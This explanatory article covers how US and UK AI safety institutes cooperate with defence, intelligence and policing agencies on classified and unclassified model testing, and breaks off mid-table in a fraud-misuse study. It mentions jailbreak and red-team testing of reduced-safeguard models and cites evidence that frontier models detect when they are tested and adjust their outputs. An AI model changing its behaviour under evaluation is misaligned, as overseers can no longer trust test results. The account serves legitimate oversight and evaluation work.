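# How AI safety institutes came to work with defence and intelligence agencies

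## AI safety institutes and the security agencies they work with

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and others later set up their own. Before these institutes existed, governments mostly had to rely on what AI companies told them about their models' capabilities. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, promised in an early statement of its mission to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time.

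Since 2024 the American and British institutes in particular have worked closely with defence, intelligence and cyber security agencies. They do so because governments worry most about models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and much of the expertise in both areas is in agencies that keep it secret.

The institutes' names have changed often enough to cause confusion. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the civilian standards agency in the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Carvao, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording almost certainly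 comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The change also removed bias from its agenda. In July 2026 it moved from the science department, which the government was dissolving, to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

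### What the institutes do

The basic unit of work is the evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks, score the results and compare them with the scores of earlier models or human experts. A pre-deployment evaluation happens before the model's public release. In late 2024, for example, the American and British institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 model on hacking, biology and software tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists that test under December 2024, a month after a similar test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

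Institutes also test models after release, as the British government explains in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, but early access is more useful because the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. This access can be extensive. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never sees, along with internal security information. Testers often want a reduced-safeguard model, meaning a version with its refusals and filters weakened or removed, because they learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them.

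Companies grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported concern about this inside the British government and the institute. Anthropic had let the institute test the previous version, and neither side explained the difference.

The simplest kind of test is a set of questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one called DualChem, which Scale AI built with the American institute. Its 600 chemistry questions are all "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it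 in most cases.

To test a model's hacking ability, testers build a practice network and have the model attack it. When the British institute did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, the model became the second to complete a multi-stage attack on a simulated company. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a company with a security team watching. The institute attributed the skill to general gains in autonomy and programming rather than to special training in hacking. If that is right, testers need to check even models that weren't intended for hacking.

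*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the British institute at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and describes the American one as having "substantially fewer resources". An institute short of people and money has an extra reason to borrow both from a larger agency.

### What the security agencies know

*Frontier AI Auditing* also observes that governments often specialise in the AI risks that match their existing security expertise. In the US and UK governments, that expertise is spread across a handful of agencies with quite different areas of knowledge.

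The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence and code-making agency, part of the defence department. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Through its interception work, it learns about foreign hacking units' tools and targets, and about software flaws that nobody has made public. In 2023 it founded a centre for AI security, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Breaking Defense reported that the centre would be part of an existing NSA unit whose task is to use the agency's "unique insights on nation-state cyber threats" in work with industry. On the centre's web page, NSA promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with companies and academics.

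This knowledge matters for scoring a test. A civilian tester can see whether a model breaks into a practice network. But for national security, the important question is whether the model did anything that a competent foreign intelligence service could not already do, and that is much harder to judge from outside.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian body in the Department of Homeland Security. It helps protect federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals. Operators tell it about weaknesses and incidents that they would not make public. It can therefore say whether a flaw that an AI model has found in a little-known industrial controller is of minor importance or affects many of the country's pumping stations.

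The Department of Energy brings knowledge of nuclear weapons to this group. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the American nuclear stockpile, and its laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia employ the people who design and check the warheads. A physicist outside that system can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct physics, but only someone who knows real designs can tell whether it would help a builder past the difficult steps.

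GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency, the counterpart to the NSA. Its public-facing part, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), publishes guidance and helps organisations that have suffered a cyberattack, and NCSC staff can check what they see against secret intelligence. CISA, by contrast, is not part of an intelligence agency. Combining public advice and signals intelligence in one organisation makes it easier to share knowledge between the two, but may make it harder for outsiders to tell which side they are hearing from.

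The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is part of the British Ministry of Defence. At Porton Down, near Salisbury, its scientists handle real chemical agents and dangerous pathogens to develop defences against them. In 2018 they identified the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisonings. This kind of chemistry depends heavily on practical knowledge that never appears in journals, such as which step fails, which shortcut works and how a substance behaves in storage. An evaluator who has only the published literature may mark a model's recipe as dangerous when it would not work, or as harmless when it contains the one hint a beginner needed.

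### Classification and clearance

Governments restrict classified information by law to people with official permission to see it. The United States has three main levels, based on how much harm a leak could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Britain's three levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers nearly all routine government business.

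A security clearance is permission, given after vetting, to see secrets up to a stated level. Investigators check things such as the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and for the higher levels they also interview people who know the applicant. In Britain, the Security Check gives access to Secret material, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting gives access to Top Secret material. The process can take months. With rare exceptions, only citizens can get American clearances, which is a problem for a field that recruits worldwide.

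A person may read classified information only if they hold a clearance at its level and need the information for their job. Intelligence agencies also put their most sensitive sources into separate compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, so two people with Top Secret clearances may be unable to discuss their work with each other.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design counts as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, and the Department of Energy issues separate clearances for it. In principle, this could cover a chatbot's answer. If it does, a tester without clearance who got a working bomb design from a model would have no right to read or publish it.

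A classified evaluation is a test in which the law restricts the questions, the threat information, the setting or the results to people with security clearance. Restricting any one of these is enough to make the evaluation classified, though the model itself may be on sale to the public.

### Secret knowledge and public trust

AI safety institutes need secret knowledge to test for weapons and hacking risks, but they also need to be open to keep their scientific credibility and the trust of foreign governments. In every arrangement with a security agency, an institute therefore has to trade some openness for access to secret knowledge, or the reverse.

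The case for secrecy is strong for the most dangerous material. A published list of the questions on which a model gives real help with a pathogen would guide anyone who wanted that help. Threat information is also sensitive because it can reveal how an agency obtained it.

Some secrecy, though, has nothing to do with national security. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so his company kept the DualChem data away from them. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, cites evidence that frontier models do so with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs. An institute can keep a question set private and still let independent scientists inspect it under an agreement. But only people with a clearance can inspect classified questions,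 and most of the people best placed to find a mistake do not have one.

Technical methods help a little. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the British institute kept its biology questions secret from Anthropic, while Anthropic kept its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) secret from the institute. The non-profit OpenMined put both into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents neither side can read. Anthropic could see the code that fed questions to the model, but not the questions. After setup, the test ran in under two hours. This solves a problem between a tester and a company, but a third party, such as a university or another government, still has to take the tester's word for what the questions were and whether the scoring made sense.

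The other difficulty is foreign trust. The American institute has an openly national brief. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists assessing "adversary SI systems" and representing American interests abroad among its tasks. A partner government may reasonably wonder whether a harsh report on a Chinese model reflects measurement or trade policy, and it cannot check if the evidence is classified. Some cooperation has continued. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* described American withdrawal from joint testing, but in July the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Cooperation is easier between two close intelligence allies, however, and their agreement may do little to reassure other governments.

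### Three degrees of integration

An AI safety institute can work with security agencies with three degrees of agency involvement. In consultation, the institute asks agencies for advice and runs its own tests. In joint testing, the agencies run part of the evaluation. Under direction, a security agency, or an official acting for the security side of government, decides what the institute tests and what happens to the results.

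| | Consultation | Joint testing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the models and the risks | The institute | Both, by agreement | The security side |
| Who runs the tests | The institute, with advice | Each runs a part | Either, on the security side's terms |
| Who sees the full results | The institute, which may share them | Both, with secret parts for cleared staff only | The security side, and the institute as far as its clearances reach |
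| Who decides what to publish | The institute | Each controls its own part | The security side |

One institute can have several of the arrangements in the table at the same time, such as consulting on chemistry, testing jointly on nuclear risks and taking orders on hacking. Official descriptions are often vague about which arrangement applies. According to NIST, CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations", a limit that goes back to a division of labour in a presidential memorandum of October 2024. NIST also says that CAISI coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence community, both to develop evaluation methods and to conduct evaluations. Help with methods could be consultation, but conducting evaluations together is joint testing, if it happens as described.

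In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the NCSC on how outsiders should report flaws in AI safeguards. This work was nearer to consultation than most. The institute presented it as a way to borrow methods from cyber security, where researchers have long reported bugs.

Direction is the hardest degree to establish from outside, because an order may leave no public record. It has also been the most fiercely disputed degree in the United States. In spring 2026, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and industry-friendly officials were competing for control of AI policy. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* called the dispute a "knife fight". In June, the president signed an order on the cyber risks of advanced models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) interpreted the order as an attempt to exercise oversight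 without giving up a general dislike of regulation.

Reporting lines were still changing that autumn. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Neither man runs an intelligence agency, but the same month Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI efforts.

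## The American division between unclassified and classified testing

In the United States, a civilian institute leads unclassified tests of AI models, and the security agencies run classified ones. President Joe Biden set out this division in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, but the division has mostly survived because the Commerce Department had already written the institute's role into a separate mandate.

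A senior Biden official called the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute", according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum is still the most detailed public account of who was supposed to test what.

### Section 3.3, clause by clause

Section 3.3 contains all the testing assignments. Clause (c) makes the institute the government's "primary" point of contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing, before or after release. It also tells the Commerce Department to build a lasting capability to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" on behalf of the whole government. This testing covers hacking, biology, chemical weapons and system autonomy (roughly, what a model can do without a human directing it), plus risks to civil rights such as bias.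 The Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear risk. Other agencies are to build "complementary voluntary classified testing" in their own fields. The section doesn't require companies to submit models for either kind of testing.

Under clause (d), the institute does not judge whether an AI system is fit for the government's own national security use, so an agency that wants a model for intelligence analysis has to do its own testing. The institute is supposed to find out what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a model, while the agency wants to know whether the model works and is reliable. For hacking, the two tests are nearly the same, because a model that finds unknown software flaws could help both criminals and the NSA. The NSA therefore has reason to measure that skill both as a threat and as a tool, while the institute is concerned only with the threat.

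Clause (e) lists the institute's duties. Within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation", it had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The institute would give its results to the national security adviser, other agencies where appropriate and the developer, along with any fixes needed before launch. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer. It also had to send the president a report at least once a year on its findings, whether the fixes had worked and how good the testing methods were. The clause does not require anyone to publish that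 report.

Clause (f) covers classified testing. It gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats, in coordination with the institute. The Department of Energy, working mainly through the NNSA, had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks. Its instruction was less binding, since it said the department "shall seek to develop" the capability, but it was much more detailed. The department was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data on weapon design. It needed automated question sets, an interface for human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points), and the technical and legal means to move a company's model into a secure facility quickly. It had to complete its first evaluations within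 30 days of the NNSA receiving a model. Where appropriate, it was also to test altered versions, such as ones given extra training that might make them more dangerous. CISA had the smallest task, which was to keep applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

Clause (g) covers chemical and biological threats, for which classified testing hardly existed yet. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for future classified evaluations, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". When government scientists check whether an AI's recipe for a pathogen would work, outsiders can easily think the government is developing the pathogen itself.

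| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing | First deadline for the classified side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The institute | NSA's AI Security Center | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | 21 February 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | The institute | A roadmap first, then an Energy Department pilot | 22 May 2025 |
| Autonomy | The institute | No agency named | None |

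One rule was meant to connect the two kinds of testing. Every agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". On paper, this made a small office in a standards agency the one place that received all the government's results, but the qualification about protected information weakened that role considerably.

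Trump took office on 20 January 2025, a month before the earliest deadline in section 3.3, so Biden's officials left the system they had designed for their successors to build.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute got one part running before the change of president. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the group as a way to carry out the memorandum's approach, although section 3.3 does not mention a task force.

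The founding members came from four departments besides Commerce. The Department of Defense sent its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces, and the NSA. Homeland Security took part along with CISA. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, joined from the health department. The Department of Energy brought ten national laboratories. Its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names them: the three weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. Neither the CIA nor the FBI is on the founding list.

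TRAINS covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The risks in section 3.3 don't include the last of these. Members are supposed to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and to conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. If they do all of this, their work will include joint testing and go well beyond consultation.

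In slides for a March 2026 meeting, NIST (2026) gave the group three goals. Two concern running the collaboration and drawing on each agency's expertise. The third is to pass what the members learn to national security partners across the government, who can use it in their own work. Some of those partners hack foreign networks. For them, a finding that a new model is unusually good at breaking into systems is both a warning and evidence that the model could help in their own operations.

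The same slides list the members as of 27 March 2026: the institute, the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The membership had not changed since the founding sixteen months earlier. Yet on 4 May NIST updated its original announcement to say that TRAINS now had "participants from more than 10 agencies". Several agencies may have joined in those five weeks. Some of the increase could also come from counting differently, since the founding list already contains about eight bodies if the NSA, CISA and the digital office are counted separately from their parent departments. The update does not name the new participants, so neither explanation can be checked.

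NIST's public descriptions of TRAINS also omit its budget, its rules of procedure and the names of individual members. They do not identify any model that the members have tested together or any joint risk assessment that they have finished. It is unclear what happens when two agencies disagree about a result, and whether the institute, as chair, can settle the dispute or only convene meetings.

### The mandate of June 2025

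When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute on 3 June 2025, he also gave it a new list of tasks. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) opens with his complaint that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", but the new mandate keeps most of the old arrangements.

The institute, now called CAISI, remained industry's primary contact in government. It still signed voluntary agreements with developers and led "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, in areas such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its link with the intelligence agencies became wider, at least on paper. The memorandum's testing clauses give only one intelligence agency, the NSA, a testing job of its own, while the mandate directs CAISI to coordinate with "the Intelligence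 Community" as a whole.

Lutnick's additions mostly concern foreign countries:

- CAISI assesses the capabilities of "adversary AI systems", the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
- It looks for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or enter a system.
- It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and works with other NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

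Testing foreign models fits easily into the institute's existing work. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so CAISI can test them without a company's permission. Its page at NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The task of securing dominance in standards, by contrast, is advocacy, and it gives the institute's evaluators a stake in how American products compare with foreign ones.

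Lutnick's instructions to CAISI omit the memorandum's testing for bias and other risks to civil rights. They also omit system autonomy, which covers some of the risks that AI safety researchers worry about most. He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks "such as" the three he named, so the institute could still test for autonomy, but its own department no longer instructed it to.

A commerce secretary's announcement cannot cancel a presidential memorandum, so the White House's instructions still applied. For the next year the institute formally had two sets of instructions, and only the older set mentioned autonomy. A third set arrived in July 2025 with the administration's AI Action Plan, which according to NIST gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations and interagency coordination. As IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out, the plan lists what agencies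 "should" do and does not legally bind them.

The order of CAISI's priorities had changed by then. NIST slides from March 2026 list five focus areas: spreading the use of AI in the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for weapons risks appears only on later slides. The open work also continues, including a chemistry benchmark that FedScoop covered in October 2026.

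### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, giving it agreements with five of the largest American developers. It had worked with the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, under agreements announced in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

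NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. The government can evaluate models before and after release, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". The NIST slides from March add that, under the agreements CAISI already had, it shares results with its partners confidentially, and the companies waive their terms of service so that testers may jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards).

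The full texts are not public. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted in May that the administration had not disclosed the details. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that within a week the Commerce Department took down its announcement, and that the link led first to an error page and later to CAISI's site. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the department gave no explanation.

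Nothing in the announcement supports reading CAISI's "more than 40 such evaluations" as 40 classified evaluations, though this figure, the one most often repeated, is sometimes read that way. The sentence before it covers evaluation before release, "post-deployment assessment and other research", and does not mention classification. Classified settings appear only in the last paragraph, as something the agreements allow. CAISI had already completed the 40 evaluations when it announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so those agreements cannot have governed them. CAISI's mandate is also to lead unclassified evaluations. Some of the 40 may have had a classified part, run with the NSA or an Energy Department laboratory, but NIST has not said how many.

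Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* correctly says in the line under its headline that the deal "allows" testing in classified environments, but two paragraphs later it overstates the deal by saying the models "will be tested in classified environments". The announcement also mentions unreleased models and missing safeguards, which readers could easily mistake for signs of classified work. Companies keep unreleased models confidential because competitors would like to see them, and testers without a security clearance can work on them.

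"Such evaluations" includes tests after release, and one model can be evaluated several times, so the figure does not mean that CAISI tested 40 models before launch.

### The rescission of June 2026

After the 2024 election, LawAI, a legal research institute, wondered whether Trump would repeal, amend or keep Biden's memorandum, since national security policy often carries over from one president to the next. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day but left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months. On 5 June 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier document "and associated guidance". In an accompanying summary, the White House blamed the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single suppliers, neither of which has much to do with who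 tests a model for nuclear knowledge.

NSPM-11 only loosely replaces Biden's provisions on testing. It is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, a subject that Biden's clause (d) had kept away from the institute. Trump did not address it to the commerce secretary, and it never mentions the Commerce Department or NIST, though it often mentions the NSA. The NSA's AI Security Center is to help build partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, and its director is to help produce standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days.

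The public text has no equivalent of the 30-day rule, the NSA's duty to coordinate its cyber tests with the institute, or the yearly reports to the president. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which might contain similar provisions. The agencies' roles have outlasted the memorandum better than their obligations to one another. For hacking, EO 14409, which Trump had signed three days earlier, set up a classified process in which the NSA's director decides which models count as the most capable. For nuclear testing, the Department of Energy's *AI* page describes the department as the government's lead, through the NNSA.

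### Weak points in the design

CAISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to models and on other officials' goodwill for influence. A developer can stop cooperating, as Anthropic did with the British institute in September 2026, and CAISI has no power to make it resume. Even when CAISI gets a model, nobody has to act on what it finds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days earlier, yet had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders.

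A lack of money makes this worse. IFP put CAISI's funds for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. It estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year for its Action Plan tasks, or $26 million for a bare-bones version. Turnover among directors has also been a problem. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that his successor resigned a few months later. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

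Weak central coordination makes duplicated work more likely. Anthropic has worked directly with the NNSA since April 2024, half a year before Biden signed the memorandum. The Department of Energy says it also coordinates on "assessments of chemical, biological, and other threats", for which the institute leads the unclassified tests and Homeland Security supplies expertise. NSPM-11 then gave the NSA and others their own partnerships with companies, and asked agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with industry "when practicable". A developer could easily face three sets of government testers asking overlapping questions.

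Some overlap is useful, because a result is more convincing when two teams reach it independently. But having several channels does not guarantee that the right people get access. CISA had been a member of TRAINS from the beginning, yet IFP notes that the agency still did not have Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it.

The hardest problem is getting classified results back to people without clearances. Under the 30-day rule, agencies had to share their results with the institute only as far as secrecy law allowed. Suppose the NNSA finds that a model can explain a difficult step in building a bomb. Which step it is, and the fact that the explanation is correct, may both be Restricted Data. An uncleared scientist at the institute can learn that there is a concern, and perhaps how serious it is, but cannot see the evidence or check the scoring. The same is true of the company's engineers,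 the only people able to fix the model. The memorandum made the institute the main channel between agencies and developers, but the institute's staff might not have been allowed to see the most dangerous findings.

Hiring more cleared staff would help, but slowly. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and the citizenship rule for clearances further reduces the number of eligible candidates. Experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed that it is difficult to assess nuclear risk without "access to highly classified information", so they turned to the security of nuclear sites and materials, which people can discuss more openly. That is sensible, but it leaves the assessment of weapon-design risks to people who already have access to the classified information.

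A better workaround is to share a tool instead of a report. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which the company built with the NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on conversations with its Claude models. This lets a company use some of the laboratories' judgement without holding their secrets. The arrangement works best for filtering users' questions and a model's answers, and is much less useful to a scientist at the institute who wants to know whether the original test was any good.

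## The British institute's ties to defence, intelligence and policing

The British institute's links with the security services are older than the institute. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in mid-2023, whose first advisers included the director of GCHQ. When the institute was renamed in February 2025, the links became more visible and expanded to include the police.

### The taskforce of 2023

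The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September 2023, after eleven weeks of work. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, named seven members of an advisory board. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the Bletchley Park summit.

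Hogarth explained the choice by saying that some risks from frontier models "touch areas of national security". His two examples were a model that writes software almost as well as a person, which could make hacking easier, and a model that is good at biology, which could add to biological threats. He also thanked the taskforce's director for his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

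The security officials were there to advise, and Hogarth gave their agencies no tests to run. This was consultation, the loosest of the three degrees of integration. He did not explain whether the three officials would pass on secret intelligence or only comment on plans. For technical work he turned to outsiders such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trail of Bits, a cyber security firm.

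The board stayed in place when the taskforce became an institute. In a 2024 review of its first year, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described the members as "National Security, technical and other specialists", and Keast-Butler and Collins were still among them. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department employed one person with experience of frontier AI. By the time of the review, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

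### Dstl and the national security community

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's partners under the new name: the defence laboratory Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the "national security community" including the NCSC, and the Home Office.

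According to the announcement, the institute would partner with Dstl. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) described the collaboration as under way and said it concerned the "dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI". These include the kind of chemistry and biology that Dstl's staff at Porton Down know about.

Kyle gave no budget, staff numbers or named project for this work, so it is unclear whether Dstl's scientists write questions, mark a model's answers or try out its instructions in a laboratory. Laboratory tests would produce the best evidence and be the hardest to discuss in public. The AI Security Institute says it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive, so the lack of public detail is weak evidence that little is happening.

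The partnership was criticised from the first day, including by the AI Now Institute, whose *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted it as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Kyle's letter doesn't directly support this interpretation, since it is about assessing what models can do, which a government can do without deploying them. But Dstl exists to serve the armed forces, and nothing Kyle published stops it from using what it learns for other defence work. AI Now's concern is reasonable, though there was little evidence for it in February 2025.

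Kyle was even vaguer about the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, universities and companies whose cyber projects overlap with the NCSC's. He said the institute worked with the laboratory but announced no joint project.

In its account of 2025, the AI Security Institute reports running "multiple exercises and briefings" with national security partners and others in government, to help them plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. It also quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on the need to think about what defending the country will involve in future. Ministers have added little. When an MP asked in February 2026 how adequate the government's modelling of frontier risks was, the AI minister's reply in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) included the general statement that the institute works with government experts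 and the "national security community", a term that could mean almost any agency.

There is better evidence that ministers have used the institute's results. In April 2026 the science secretary and the security minister wrote a joint public letter to business leaders about hacking (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they relied on the institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The institute was then still part of the science department, which it left three months later.

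### The criminal misuse team

Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team was to study fraud and other crimes, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Neither subject appears in Hogarth's 2023 report, so the team expanded the institute's work.

The criminal misuse team took some time to staff. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that the institute was advertising for a head of criminal misuse work in July, five months after the announcement, though someone may have been running the team in the meantime. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists two other vacancies, for researchers to build tests of AI agents and of models that handle images, audio and video. It also describes "active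 collaboration" with national security partners and experts on serious crime inside government.

The institute has also funded outside researchers. The trade body techUK (2025) reported that the institute's Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, would pay for research on preventing misuse, including crime and dual-use science. The AI Security Institute says its grant funding for all subjects is more than £15 million.

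The most detailed public result is a February 2026 study of fraud, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic and helped write the marking scheme.

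For each type of fraud, the researchers imagined three criminals: an amateur working alone, a lone operator with technical skills, and an organised group. They divided the crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and asked the model two questions at each stage. They made the same requests both with an openly stated intent to commit fraud and with an innocent excuse, such as preparing a talk on security. In some runs, they also added instructions meant to jailbreak the model. They graded 20,088 answers in total.

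Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers on two scales from 1 to 6. One measured whether an answer contained material a criminal could use, and the other whether it went beyond what a web search would give. On the first scale, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts fairly well, though less closely than the experts agreed with one another (0.72 compared with 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| | All models | Models retrained to remove safeguards |
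|---|---|---|
| Answers with material ready for immediate use, or better | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Answers with detailed guidance of the kind found in specialised communities, or better | 7.5% | 10.7% |

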